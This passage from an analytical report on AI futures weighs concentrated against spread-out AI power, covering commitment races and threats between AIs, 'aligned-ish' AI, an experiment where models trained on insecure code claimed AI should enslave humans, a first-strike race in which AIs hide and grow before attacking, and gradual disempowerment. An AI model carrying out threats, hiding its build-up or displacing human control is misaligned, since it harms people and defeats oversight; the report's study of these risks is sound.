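| **A negotiates** | A gets 50, B gets 50 | A gets 40, B gets 60 |
| **A locks in a demand for 60%** | A gets 60, B gets 40 | A gets −60, B gets −60 |

Each AI would have been 100 better off accepting the other's demand. The table does not include the suffering of any minds created in pain to carry out the threats.

Locking in could still look sensible beforehand. An AI that saw a 5% chance of the other AI locking in would expect to get 54 from locking in and 49.5 from negotiating. Locking in has the higher expected value as long as that chance is below about 9%. If both AIs reason this way, both lock in, and the disaster that each thought unlikely happens.

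An AI that has seen its rival's commitment should give way and take 40. Each AI therefore has a reason to commit first, which creates a commitment race. The danger is greatest when it takes time for one side to verify the other's commitment. DiGiovanni adds in *A high-level model of AI bargaining* that an AI might deliberately stop receiving information so that its rival gains nothing by committing early. But the rival might do the same, and then neither would know what the other had demanded.

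### Can AI systems avoid this?

Center on Long-Term Risk is working on bargaining methods that would leave every side better off, whatever strategies they started with. One is simulated conflict, in which the AIs agree to honour the result of a simulated war if bargaining fails. In one example, the winner might get 60 and the loser 40, so two equally strong AIs would each expect 50 instead of −60.

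Another is to give an AI a surrogate goal, something harmless that it cares about slightly more than its real goal. Clifton's example is an AI that treats a threat to simulate clouds as seriously as a threat against what its overseers value. Rivals would then threaten to simulate clouds, and nobody would suffer if they carried out the threat.

*Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* argues that AIs that are transparent enough to each other would have their own reasons to avoid catastrophic bargaining failures. DiGiovanni expects AIs to use methods for avoiding them by default, but not with overwhelming confidence. An AI or its developers might make a crude early commitment that rules these methods out. An AI might also demand more if it knew that failure would do little harm, which gives its rivals a reason to refuse the arrangement.

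Much depends on which abilities AI systems gain first. Clifton worries that early systems may be able to start destructive conflicts before they can inspect each other or make trustworthy promises. Making commitments more credible could also backfire, because it makes threats more credible too.

The strongest suffering-focused argument for concentrating power is that a single authority would have no rival on Earth to threaten it. But threats might be most likely during the struggle to become that authority. Fanatics would make the struggle more dangerous because people believe their threats more readily than their promises. Even a secure authority might one day meet an alien civilization that could threaten it.

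### AI that is almost aligned

An AI with goals wholly unlike ours might have little interest in minds. One that shared most human values would care about minds and might create a great many of them, so a small mistake in its goals could cause more suffering. For example, an AI told to make as many happy minds as possible might misunderstand happiness and create vast numbers of minds that suffered. Rivals could also try to blackmail an AI with the right values by threatening to cause suffering, which would not work on an AI that didn't care about suffering.

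Gloor, who calls such systems "aligned-ish", offers this as a possibility that needs more research. The main objection is that an AI with alien goals might also create suffering minds because they were useful. Gloor thinks most near misses would cause about as much suffering as an AI with alien goals would, and only a few would be much worse.

Even a few very bad near misses could make alignment work increase expected suffering. Suppose an unaligned AI causes 10 units of suffering, a well-aligned one causes 1, and a near miss causes 10 in most cases but 1,000 in the worst ones. Suppose also that alignment work makes an unaligned AI ten percentage points less likely, with eight of those points going to good alignment and two to near misses. The work then reduces expected suffering only if fewer than about 3.6% of near misses are of the worst kind. No one has evidence precise enough to tell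 whether the true figure is above or below that.

Experiments show that a narrow flaw in training can have broad effects. In one experiment listed in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research*, researchers trained language models to write insecure computer code, and the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated subjects and claimed that AI should enslave humans. Some models gave misaligned answers up to half the time. This makes it more plausible that an AI could become malicious by accident, but it does not show that nearly aligned AI would cause more suffering than AI with alien goals.

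The near-miss argument does not clearly favour either arrangement. A near miss by a single authority could affect the whole future. Many developers would make more attempts, so a near miss somewhere would be likelier, but each developer would control less. Spreading power out also brings the danger that AIs with human values might share the world with others willing to threaten them.

### How much rests on history

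| Route to vast suffering | Historical evidence | What rests on theory |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel or fanatical rulers | Modern dictatorships and mass killings | That AI could keep them in power and let them create victims on a cosmic scale |
| Neglected minds | Slavery and factory farming | That digital minds can suffer |
| Threats and commitment races | Sieges, wars and failed negotiations | That advanced AIs would lock in incompatible demands and carry out threats of vast suffering |
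| Near misses | None | The whole argument |

The historical evidence is strongest for cruel rulers, but it gives little reassurance about rare disasters. Of the 116 mass killings since 1800 that each killed more than 100,000 people, the ten worst account for 68% of the deaths. When a few events cause most of the harm, a long quiet period is weak evidence about how bad the next event might be.

### What to find out before choosing

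A suffering-focused person could compare concentrated and spread-out power by estimating how much each route to vast suffering adds under each arrangement. In this invented example, 100 points stand for a universe devoted entirely to suffering, and near misses add the same number of points to both arrangements.

| Source of suffering | Concentration | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Cruel or fanatical rulers | 10 | 3 |
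| Neglected minds | 4 | 8 |
| Threats carried out | 0 | $t$ |
| **Total** | **14** | **11 + $t$** |

Diffusion is better if threats add fewer than 3 points. This person should therefore want to know whether AIs will be able to verify each other's commitments before they can do great damage, and whether their developers have made safer ways of bargaining possible.

The comparison also depends on who would hold concentrated power. If careful screening cut the danger of a sole ruler from 10 points to 2, concentration would be better even if nobody ever carried out a threat. But Althaus and Baumann point out that most current tests for malevolent traits rely on interviews and questionnaires, which a clever liar can pass.

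Protecting digital minds could also change the answer. If rival powers agreed on welfare rules that halved the harm from neglect, diffusion would be better as long as threats added fewer than 7 points. The same rules could help under concentration, but only if the authority adopted them before fixing its values or could still be persuaded to change those values.

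## Whether civilization would recover from disorderly conflict

In the worked example, the main cost of spreading AI power was a 20% chance of disorderly conflict. Weights of 0.8 and 0.3 for that conflict led to opposite choices. The case for a high weight is that wars end, while a tyranny kept in power by AI might not. Even a war that killed 99% of people, like the one in Parfit's comparison, would leave survivors who could start again. On this argument, disorder is the lesser evil. It has four premises:

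- Some people survive the conflict.
- The survivors rebuild an advanced civilization.
- The rebuilt world is no worse than the one it replaces.
- The conflict ends, and does not leave a permanent ruler behind.

### Famine after a nuclear war

Nobody has fought a war with advanced AI, so the best evidence about survival comes from research on nuclear war. A nuclear war might kill most of its victims through hunger. Ord describes how firestorms could carry smoke from burning cities into the upper atmosphere, too high for rain to wash it out. The smoke would darken and cool the planet for years and ruin harvests even in countries that stayed out of the war.

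Xia and colleagues (2022) modeled how six nuclear war scenarios would affect climate, crops and fisheries. In the largest, the attackers use 4,400 weapons and the fires send 150 million tonnes of soot into the upper atmosphere. The explosions kill about 360 million people, and the calories from the world's main crops fall by around 90% within four years. According to *Extinction of the human species*, a 2025 review, Xia and colleagues estimate that more than five billion people could die after a war between the United States and Russia, and more than two billion after one between India and Pakistan. Even the largest war would leave food for about a billion people. Australia would do better than most countries because the cold would do little harm to its wheat.

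These estimates depend on how much soot the fires produce. Reisner and colleagues, at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, expect much less soot to reach the upper atmosphere. *Nuclear war, nuclear winter, and the food system* (Jehn, 2026) reports that outsiders cannot reproduce the Los Alamos calculations because the data and code are hard to get. It also reports criticism that the group behind most nuclear winter studies makes overly pessimistic assumptions. Published views range from "nuclear winter is impossible" to "nuclear winter is guaranteed", partly because nobody knows how well modern cities would burn.

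The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) adds that uncertainty builds up at every step from the first explosion to the famine. Some earlier studies assumed that countries would fire all their weapons, but they would more likely fire about half. The largest scenario the National Academies propose for future research has 2,000 warheads, fewer than half as many as the largest in Xia's work.

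How people respond could matter as much as the soot. Xia and colleagues assumed that countries would stop trading food and would adapt only a little. In *Food system adaptation and maintaining trade could mitigate global famine*, Rivers, Hinge and colleagues (2024) modelled the same amount of soot but let countries ration food, plant hardier crops and quickly expand production of foods that depend less on the climate, such as seaweed and protein grown by microbes. In their model, countries could feed everyone if they did all this and kept trading. With no trade and no adaptation, the model also predicts a global famine.

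The full recovery that Rivers and colleagues think possible depends on trade and cooperation, which a disorderly conflict would threaten. They warn that fighting after the disaster would hinder adaptation. Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) found in *Food Trade Disruption After Global Catastrophes* that many countries would lose 50–100% of their food imports after a sudden loss of sunlight. The world stores only about nine months' worth of food, and a few export bans could lead frightened governments to impose more, as happened on a small scale during the rice crisis of 2007–08. A war that no authority could stop would probably lead to something closer to the famine Xia describes than to full recovery.

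### How few survivors would be enough

Even a famine that killed five billion people would leave humanity far from extinction. The researcher Luisa Rodriguez estimates that 100 to 1,000 people would be enough to repopulate the Earth. She also judges how likely each of three catastrophes is to cause extinction within about a generation.

| Share of people killed | Survivors | Other damage | Chance of extinction |
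|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 billion | None | Exceedingly unlikely |
| 90% | 800 million | Ruined infrastructure and a severe change in climate | Very unlikely |
| 99.99% | 800,000 | The same, possibly with biological weapons as well | Fairly unlikely |

In Rodriguez's view, extinction becomes more likely than not only when the number of survivors falls to somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000.

Leftover food and goods would keep some survivors alive for one to ten years, giving them time to learn to farm and fish. Learning might be hard, as it was for the more than 100 explorers of the Franklin expedition, who died slowly in the Arctic because they could not hunt as the local Inuit did. But one to two billion people today are subsistence farmers. Rodriguez expects that after a catastrophe that killed half of humanity, more than 50 million people would still have the land, tools and skills to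 feed themselves.

Survivors would also live in scattered groups, so a drought or an epidemic that destroyed one group might spare the others. Suppose 8 million people survive and each group has a 99% chance of dying out. If the groups' fates are independent, the chance that all $n$ groups die out is $0.99^n$. With 800 groups of 10,000 people, that is about 1 in 3,000. It is 45% with 80 groups of 100,000 and 92% with eight groups of a million. Rodriguez finds it implausible that groups as large as 100,000 would each have a 99% chance of dying out.

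The independence assumption is more realistic for droughts than for weapons. If there is a 5% chance that a single threat, such as an engineered disease or an AI that hunts down survivors, kills every group, the risk of extinction is at least 5% however many groups there are. Rodriguez's worst case includes biological weapons, but not machines that go on attacking after most people are dead. We can be fairly confident that some people would survive a nuclear war, but less confident that anyone would survive a war between advanced AI systems.

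### Would the survivors rebuild?

Human populations have often crashed and recovered. Jehn's *How long until recovery after collapse* describes a study by Riris and colleagues (2024) that used radiocarbon dates to trace population changes over the last 30,000 years. Most declines took 100 to 500 years to reverse, and the longest took 2,000. Societies that had suffered more declines recovered faster, so modern civilization, which has experienced few, might recover more slowly.

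A Happier World, a video channel, gives more examples in its summary of a chapter from MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*. Europe regained its population about two centuries after the Black Death, and Hiroshima did so within a decade of the atomic bomb. The city of Rome did not return to its ancient peak population until the 1930s, some 1,400 years after the empire fell. But no collapse in history has killed more than 20% of the world's people, so none closely resembles a global war.

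Past collapses were also regional, so other societies remained to help or take over. Rome carried on much of what Greece had begun, and the world economy absorbed the shock when the Second World War devastated Europe. After a global collapse, there might be no outsiders left to do this (*A (Very) Short History of the Collapse of Civilizations*).

If survivors lost even farming, their descendants would probably invent it again. People invented it independently in several parts of the world, all after the climate became warm and stable about 11,700 years ago. The Industrial Revolution, however, happened only once, in eighteenth-century Britain. Rodriguez notes that this could mean it needed rare luck. It could also mean that industry spread too fast for any other country to invent it separately. Song dynasty China had blast furnaces, printing and water-powered textile machines by the twelfth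 century, and some historians think China or ancient Rome could have industrialized. Rodriguez's best guess is that the right conditions would arise once in 10,000 years.

If a catastrophe killed 99% of people, the 80 million survivors would be about as many as were alive in 2500 BC, but they would have machines to copy, books to read and probably some engineers and chemists. Rodriguez's best guess is that they would regain modern technology within 100 to 3,700 years, with a pessimistic range of 1,000 to 33,000 years. Judging by how long the genus *Homo* has existed, Rodriguez puts the risk of natural extinction at about 1 in 870,000 a year. At that rate, the chance of recovering before a natural extinction is between 97% and 99.99%.

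This calculation assumes that people will industrialize again if they last long enough. They might never do so, for three main reasons:

- *Fuel and metals.* Earlier generations have already used much of the coal and ore that was easy to reach. MacAskill expects that 80 million people without accessible coal would find it very hard to industrialize. Charcoal might replace some of it, but nobody has shown that it could do so on the scale required.
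- *Population.* *Irrecoverable collapse* draws on two economics papers to argue that a small population will not necessarily grow back. Fewer people also make fewer discoveries, so a small population might stay poor. If this cut the number of future lives by 99.9%, it would be almost as bad as extinction on the total view.
- *Climate.* In a later note, Rodriguez calls the estimates above a rough draft that is probably wrong in places, and thinks permanent stagnation is somewhat more likely than the draft implies. The main reason is that extreme global warming could make farming difficult for hundreds of thousands of years.

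Jehn estimates that going from hunting and gathering to an industrial economy would take about 5,000 years under good conditions: 2,000 to establish farming, 2,500 to build a complex society and 500 to industrialize. China cut its farm workforce from about 80% to 25% in 50 years, but it was able to copy countries that had already industrialized. Jehn thinks people would probably get back to pre-industrial life within a few thousand years, but is unsure whether they would industrialize again.

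On the total view, a delay of a few thousand years hardly matters if civilization eventually recovers, and the same is true of a temporary dystopia. MacAskill thinks recovery is likely even if 99% of people die. The researcher Haydn Belfield, in a comment on the video, also calls unrecoverable collapse unlikely, though not impossible. They base this mainly on the knowledge and tools that would survive, because a single Industrial Revolution is little evidence of how easily another would happen.

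### Would the rebuilt world be worse?

A collapse can leave some people better off. In *Goliath's Curse*, Luke Kemp, Cremer's co-author on *Democratising Risk*, argues that most people gained from many of the collapses in the archaeological record. After the fall of Rome, for example, people were taller and healthier. When an empire collapsed, its rulers could no longer take as much from everyone else, and wealth and power became more evenly spread. *The people's history of collapse* points out that collapse could free slaves and improve poorer people's lives, though the effects depended heavily on place and period.

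Kemp's history supports the view that disorder can be better than oppression. But a Roman farmer could keep farming after an emperor fell, whereas billions of people today depend on industrial food, water and power. People who starved in a collapse today would gain nothing from a fairer society afterwards. Kemp also wants to avoid collapse, and calls for countries to shrink their nuclear arsenals, cut carbon emissions and become more democratic.

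Belfield thinks the most important question about recovery is which ethical and political systems would dominate the rebuilt world, because they could be much worse than today's. Gloor also expected a rebuilt civilization to be worse than ours. A commenter on *Irrecoverable collapse* worries more that a catastrophe short of collapse could push the world towards totalitarianism or give AI systems worse values. Another commenter found it hard to see how a war or pandemic could produce a totalitarian government for the whole world.

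Fascists took power in Italy and Germany after the First World War, while West Germany and Japan became stable democracies after the Second. But the occupying armies of richer countries helped create those democracies, and a global collapse would leave nobody to do the same.

Even a rebuilt world with good values would have to face the original danger again. *Fruit-picking as an existential risk* defines recovery as regaining technology up to the level at which a civilization could destroy itself. Suppose a civilization at that level has a 75% chance of getting through safely and otherwise collapses, and each collapse has a 90% chance of ending in recovery. If a safe passage is worth 1 and failure to recover is worth 0, the value $V$ of reaching that level satisfies

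$$V = 0.75 + 0.25 \times 0.9 \times V,$$

so $V$ is about 0.97. A collapse is worth 0.9 × 0.97, or about 0.87. The weight would be lower if each attempt used up more fuel and metal, since later recoveries would then be harder.

*Fruit-picking as an existential risk* also suggests measuring catastrophes in "units of extinction", meaning the loss they cause as a share of the loss from extinction. The collapse in this example causes a loss of 0.1 units. A catastrophe that led to a world worse than an empty one would cause a loss of more than 1 unit.

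### The danger of a race to strike first

The recovery argument also assumes that the conflict ends in a way that lets people rebuild. In *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?*, the AI safety researcher Seth Herd argues that it might end with one winner who takes everything. Herd's argument has four steps:

1. Developers solve alignment, but their AI systems follow the orders of whoever owns them.
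2. Nobody manages to stop other people from building similar systems.
3. More and more people therefore own AI that can improve itself, and can then use its new abilities to improve further.
4. Sooner or later, an owner orders an AI to hide, grow stronger and attack, and whoever does this first probably wins.

The danger grows with the number of owners. Suppose each has a 0.1% chance per year of ordering such an attack. With nine owners, as many as there are nuclear powers, there is a 64% chance that nobody attacks in 50 years. With 1,000 owners, there is a 37% chance that nobody attacks in the first year. Herd thinks a handful of governments might keep the peace for a while, but not indefinitely, and so would prefer that few people hold such systems.

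Fear could lead even peaceful owners to attack. Suppose peace is worth 100 to an owner, a successful first strike is worth 80, and being attacked first is worth 0. The owner does better by striking if the chance that somebody else will strike first is above 20%. If each rival has a 2% chance of doing so, the chance that at least one will is 18% with ten rivals and 33% with 20. The owner would therefore keep the peace with ten rivals but attack with 20.

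A successful first strike could end the disorder quickly, but the people most willing to strike would be the most likely to rule afterwards, perhaps permanently. If the winner killed everyone else, few people would be left to rebuild.

### Does attack beat defence?

Herd's argument depends on attack being easier than defence. Herd quotes Eli Tyre, who reached similar conclusions and says this would require the fighting to shift to a field where attackers, or the more intelligent side, have the advantage. The weapons would also have to be cheap or easy to develop in secret. Tyre thinks all this is likely because attackers can choose where to fight, so defenders have to be strong everywhere at once. For example, if defence had an independent 95% chance of holding in each of ten fields, it would have about a 60% chance of holding in all ten.

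Sceptics reply that new technology has rarely given attack or defence a lasting advantage. The cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s, yet hackers have not overwhelmed the internet. Sequencing a human genome has become about a million times cheaper, with no noticeable rise in biological attacks. The share of people killed in wars also showed no clear long-term trend between 1400 and 2013. This may be because everyone has to both attack and defend. Invaders must hold the land they capture, and hackers must protect their own computers.

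War deaths are a poor measure of this balance, however, because strong defences can make wars longer and deadlier, as they did in the First World War. Some inventions have also clearly favoured either attack or defence. Cannons made castles far less useful, while machine guns and barbed wire made attacks much harder. Even if the balance always returned to normal, a brief advantage might be enough for a conqueror who could make the conquest permanent. An AI that did not need air or food could use weapons that harm only living things without having to defend itself against them.

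The record for individuals is less reassuring than the record for states, because modern firearms and explosives let one person kill far more people than in the past. Both records also cover a period when people planned and carried out attacks themselves, which AI could change.

Defences could improve too. AI that can help someone design a disease could also help others make a vaccine, and AI could find and repair weak points in computer networks before attackers used them. Herd accepts that security might improve, but thinks an attacker could hide and grow until it had a weapon that would get past strong defences. A coalition of AI owners could look for hidden projects through worldwide surveillance, perhaps encrypted to protect people's privacy. Herd does not know whether such encryption is possible, and without it the surveillance would carry some of the same dangers as a tyranny.

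The history of technology is good evidence that spreading AI would not inevitably lead to disaster. It is weaker evidence about Herd's race, where one successful attack would be enough. Much therefore depends on whether defenders could spot a hidden build-up in time.

### Competition without a war

Rivalry could also do permanent harm without fighting. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could slowly lose control of their civilization even if no AI tried to take over. Economies, states and cultures serve people fairly well today, partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human work. Workers receive about 60% of US national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending.

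If AI could do the work better and more cheaply than people, companies that kept humans in charge would lose business to those that did not. Governments that taxed AI profits instead of wages would have less reason to listen to voters. Companies could use their growing wealth to influence politics and culture, making it harder for people to vote for protection. In an 80,000 Hours interview, David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, said that "life can only get so bad when you're needed." A state run by machines could fail to meet people's basic needs without collapsing.

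Kulveit and colleagues distinguish between relative and absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people grow richer but control a shrinking share of the economy. Suppose people start with 90% of the world's wealth and their wealth grows by 3% a year, while wealth controlled by AI systems grows by 10%. After a century, people would be 19 times as rich but hold only about 1% of the total. In absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until many could no longer afford necessities. Kulveit and colleagues think this could lead to extinction.

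The main objection is that people would have AI advisers too, which could warn them of the danger and help them organize against it. Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope but doubts it would be enough. People can all see a bad outcome coming and still fail to cooperate to prevent it, as countries have done before wars. Governments might also stop citizens from using AI that was good at organizing protests against them. Duvenaud expects a gradual loss of influence would probably be followed by a faster one, such as a coup.

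The argument that disorder is the lesser evil because it is temporary is weaker if competition can continue without a collapse. There would then be no clear moment to rebuild, and the competition could last as long as the competitors did. Spreading AI power widely at the start would not prevent this, since competition could still move control from people to machines. A single authority could stop the race, but it would no longer need human workers either, so people would have to rely on its goodwill.

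### What disorder is worth

These premises can be combined into a value weight. Let $s$ be the chance that some people survive, $r$ the chance that they rebuild, $v$ the value of the rebuilt world, and $e$ the chance that the conflict ends without a permanent ruler or endless competition. If every other result is worth 0, the weight of disorder is

$$w_m = s \times r \times v \times e.$$

Each row in this table gives the weight that disorder would have if the other premises were certain. The hopeful figure for rebuilding is the bottom of Rodriguez's range, and the hopeful figure for the rebuilt world comes from the example of repeated collapse. The other figures are illustrative guesses.

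| Premise | Hopeful weight | Cautious weight | Main reason for caution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some people survive | 0.99 | 0.9 | Weapons that reach every group |
| They rebuild | 0.97 | 0.5 | Industry has started only once |
| The rebuilt world is as good | 0.97 | 0.7 | Harsher values after the war |
| The conflict ends well | 0.9 | 0.4 | A race to strike first, or gradual disempowerment |
| **All four** | **0.84** | **0.13** | |

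With the forecasts in the original example, the break-even weight for dystopia is about 0.45 under the hopeful weight and about −0.5 under the cautious one. Someone who rates a permanent dystopia at 0, as bad as extinction, should therefore choose diffusion under the hopeful weight and concentration under the cautious one.

The cautious weight of 0.13 is too low if many conflicts stop before civilization collapses. If half did, the doubts about survival and rebuilding would apply only to the other half, and the weight would rise to about 0.20. But 0.13 is too high for someone who thinks a victor's rule would be worse than extinction. If 30% of conflicts ended in a permanent tyranny worth −0.5, the weight would fall to about −0.02.

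The calculation is different for people who care mainly about those alive today, because a recovery that takes a thousand years would come too late for anyone alive today. If a war killed five billion of the world's eight billion people, its weight on this view would be at most about 0.38, even if civilization were certain to recover.

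## How the public and effective altruists rank these outcomes

Parfit predicted that most people would see a war that kills 99% of humanity as closer to extinction than to peace. Psychologists have since tested his prediction and asked how much happiness it takes to make up for suffering. Effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, held a public vote on extinction in 2025.

### Parfit's question in surveys

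Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019), in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*, asked British people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that immediately kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills everyone. They replaced Parfit's 99% with 80% to make recovery more plausible. Participants who ranked extinction worst and no catastrophe best then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% dying or the one between 80% and everyone dying. Some participants saw a changed version:

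- *Zebras.* The catastrophes kill zebras instead of people.
- *Sterilization.* The catastrophes leave people unable to have children but kill nobody, much like Glover's pill.
- *Reminder.* A note asks participants to consider the long-term consequences, and points out that survivors could recover and go on to a long future.
- *Utopia.* If anyone survives, humanity recovers and lives for a very long time without war, crime or depression.

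The table gives the share who thought the second difference was greater, as Parfit did.

| Version | British public | US public | Oxford students | Effective altruists focused on existential risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | | |
| Sterilization | 47% | 29% | | |
| Reminder | 50% | 39% | | |
| Utopia | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

The British sample had 1,251 people, the American one 855 and the Oxford one 196. The effective altruist sample had only 71 people, all of whom named reducing existential risk as their most important cause, so it does not represent the whole movement.

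Each answer implies a rough value for the 80% catastrophe on a scale where no catastrophe is worth 1 and extinction is worth 0. People who think the first difference is greater value it below 0.5, and people who agree with Parfit value it above 0.5. In the worked example, the break-even weight for dystopia is exactly 0 when disorder has a weight of 0.5. So if disorder meant a catastrophe like this one and dystopia were as bad as extinction, most of the public should choose concentration, and most of the effective altruists in this sample should choose diffusion.

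Schubert and colleagues think people focus on the victims and neglect the long-term consequences. Beliefs about the future also matter. In a separate sample of 183 Americans, participants expected the future to be about as good as the present, and the more optimistic ones considered extinction worse. The utopia version stipulates a full recovery and a wonderful future, and most people agreed with Parfit once they accepted those assumptions. Much of the gap between Parfit and the public may therefore come from different forecasts. But the reminder and the utopia text may also have hinted at the answer the researchers expected.

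People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were somewhat more likely to agree with Parfit. This does not show that Parfit is right, since reflective people could all be making the same mistake.

The percentages also leave out people who did not rank "no catastrophe" as best and extinction as worst. In the original version, this was 17% of the British sample and 34% of the Oxford students, who were not asked to compare the differences. Anyone who thought extinction better than a ruined world would be in this group.

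### How much happiness makes up for suffering

Caviola, Althaus and colleagues (2022), in *Population ethical intuitions*, asked Americans to imagine a world of 1,000 people, some happy and the rest unhappy, and to say what percentage would have to be happy for it to be better for the world to exist than not. If the happiness and unhappiness were equally intense, a classical utilitarian would say just over 50%.

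| Feelings described | Average share who must be happy | Happy people per unhappy person |
|---|---|---|
| Like falling in love, and like being tortured | 76% | 3.1 |
| Extreme happiness and extreme suffering | 72% | 2.6 |
| Mild happiness and extreme suffering | 82% | 4.5 |
| Extreme happiness and mild suffering | 62% | 1.6 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering | 65% | 1.8 |
| Mild happiness and mild suffering, described as equally intense | 62% | 1.6 |

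The first row comes from a study of 474 people. Some of them answered about the share of a lifetime instead and gave almost the same figure, 75%. Participants may have thought that torture was more intense than falling in love. To rule this out, the study in the last row told 278 people that anyone in the imagined world would regard an hour of each feeling, taken together, as neutral. The average was still 62%, but the most common answer was 51%. The 37% of participants who said 50% or 51% weighed happiness and suffering about equally.

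By any of these figures, the paradise in which 1% of people are miserable is far better than an empty world. A dystopia in which 30% were miserable and the rest happy would be better than an empty world for someone who requires 62% of people to be happy, and worse for someone who requires 76%.

The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* argues from these results that ordinary views support a focus on preventing futures with many miserable beings. The ratio alone does not establish this. With the invented numbers used earlier for Gloor's four futures, someone who counts suffering three times as heavily as happiness would value turning business as usual into an astronomical paradise at 5,002, and turning astronomical suffering into business as usual at 2,998. But people may also care more about the number of miserable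 lives than the number of happy ones. Caviola and colleagues describe a survey by the economist Dean Spears in which 69% of participants preferred a smaller population to a larger one if the lives were bad, while 46% preferred the larger population if the lives were excellent.

The public does not seem to share the procreation asymmetry. Caviola and colleagues asked 157 people about adding one person to a world of a million people whose lives were neutral. Participants thought adding a very happy person improved the world about as much as adding a very unhappy one worsened it. In another of Spears's studies, only about 15% thought that a future child's suffering, but not its happiness, mattered to a couple's decision to have the child. In *Unjournal eval of Caviola et al 2022 population ethical*, Stijn Bruers has only weak confidence in the Caviola finding, because people's answers may depend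 on which other populations they could choose.

People require a much higher ratio of happy to suffering people when they must create a world than when they only judge one. In a pilot study, 172 participants could press a button to create a world in which 10 people generally suffered. The median participant wanted 1,000 happy people in it, or 100 for each sufferer. In an older pilot, only 14 people considered a case where one person would suffer a minute of intense pain so that others could each have a minute of similarly intense pleasure. All but one said that no number of beneficiaries would be enough. Gloor's threshold for a clearly downside-focused view was a ratio of at least 100, so the public could look upside-focused when judging a world and downside-focused when creating one. Some of the difference may come from a reluctance to cause harm, which is a view about what people may do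 rather than how good a world is.

### Priorities, wording and "forever"

People rank extinction lower when they have to compare it with other problems. In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction* (Coleman, Caviola and colleagues, 2026), 63% of 185 Americans agreed that reducing the risk of extinction should be society's very highest priority. But when 251 other Americans ranked eight issues, extinction came sixth, behind health care, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order. It ranked above only transport and car crashes.

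The share of people who call extinction bad also depends on how many answers they can choose from. When Schubert and colleagues let participants choose only between "bad" and "not bad", 78% called extinction bad. Coleman and colleagues added the option "neither good nor bad", and 69% of their first American sample and 70% of 143 Chinese participants called extinction bad. In both countries, fewer than one in ten called it good.

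The median American put the chance of extinction this century at 5% and thought it would have to be 30% to become the top priority. For the median Chinese participant, the figures were 15% and 40%. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be to become the top priority. This lowered the median threshold for human extinction from 20% to 9.5%, but participants gave extinction about the same priority as before. In another study, a 10–15 minute lesson on expected value also left priorities unchanged.

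A lower threshold did not raise the priority people gave extinction, though it should have if they were multiplying a probability by a value weight, as the calculations in this report do. So we cannot safely infer how bad people think an outcome is from what they prioritize.

Permanence may be even harder to judge. Caviola and colleagues cite research in which people offered roughly the same amount to save 2,000, 20,000 or 200,000 birds. Someone who reacted similarly to time would rate a thousand-year dystopia about as bad as a billion-year one. People also tend to judge populations partly by average welfare. Participants even preferred adding suffering people to a miserable world if this raised the average, though reflection strengthened their preference for better total welfare. Judging by the average ignores duration, since a billion years of misery have the same average as one year.

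Surveys like these measure how common different weights are, not which weights are right. People who answer Parfit's question by counting deaths might be overlooking the future, or might have considered it and decided that people alive now matter more. In *The psychology of population ethics*, an online discussion of the Caviola studies, one of the researchers says the main aim was to describe people's views and warns against simply accepting lay intuitions.

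### What AI surveys leave out

No survey from 2025 or 2026 seems to ask people to choose between authoritarian control of AI and losing control of it, or between either of these and extinction. Some surveys ask how strongly people agree with the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Someone could agree strongly and still prefer that risk to permanent tyranny.

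Coleman and colleagues published their results in 2026 but collected the data between 2022 and 2024, before much of the recent progress in AI. They asked about extinction in general and recommend that future studies compare it with catastrophes that people survive.

A direct survey could describe a permanent dictatorship backed by AI and ask people what risk of extinction they would accept to replace it with a flourishing future. Someone who would accept a risk of up to 30% would be giving the dictatorship a weight of 0.7. The survey would have to describe life under the dictatorship in detail, or participants might imagine anything from a terror state to a prosperous autocracy.

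### The EA Forum vote

The EA Forum held a debate week from 17 to 23 March 2025. In the post *Announcing*, the organizer, Toby Tremlett, set out the statement for debate, which was that effort "on the margin" does more good preventing "our extinction" than "increasing the value of futures where we survive". Voters rated the statement on a scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement.

*Best of*, the forum's summary of the week, shows the final vote only as a picture, without totals. The positions displayed next to comments give a partial view. Among 21 of the most upvoted commenters, 16 disagreed with the statement and five agreed. Their positions ranged from 100% disagreement to 79% agreement, with a median of 43% disagreement. Commenters may not be typical of voters.

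A vote did not reveal how much a person valued each outcome, because "on the margin" refers to where extra effort would do the most good. In Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025), the commenter Buck wrote that improving good futures was probably more important than preventing extinction, but agreed with the statement because improving them was much harder. A negative utilitarian disagreed because they saw nothing bad in extinction itself. Another commenter thought the future looked worse than nothing on its current path. When asked why they did not work to increase the risk of extinction, they replied that this would be hard to do without breaking good rules such as not lying or killing.

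The definition of extinction caused more confusion. "Our" referred to all intelligent life that began on Earth, so an AI replacing humanity did not count as extinction. Cotton-Barratt thought existential risk from AI deserved the most attention, but he disagreed with the statement because, under this definition, he counted most work on that risk as improving futures in which "we" survive. Another user thought he had voted the wrong way by mistake. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly with the statement.

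Tremlett considered changing the definition so that a takeover by unconscious AI would count as extinction, but one by AIs whose lives had moral value would not. Cotton-Barratt objected that people who disagreed about what was valuable would then disagree about what counted as extinction.

The definition also put rule by an immortal dictator on the "value of the future" side, so someone who feared tyranny most had to vote the same way as someone who expected a good future and wanted to improve it. The vote therefore cannot show how effective altruists rank dystopia against extinction.

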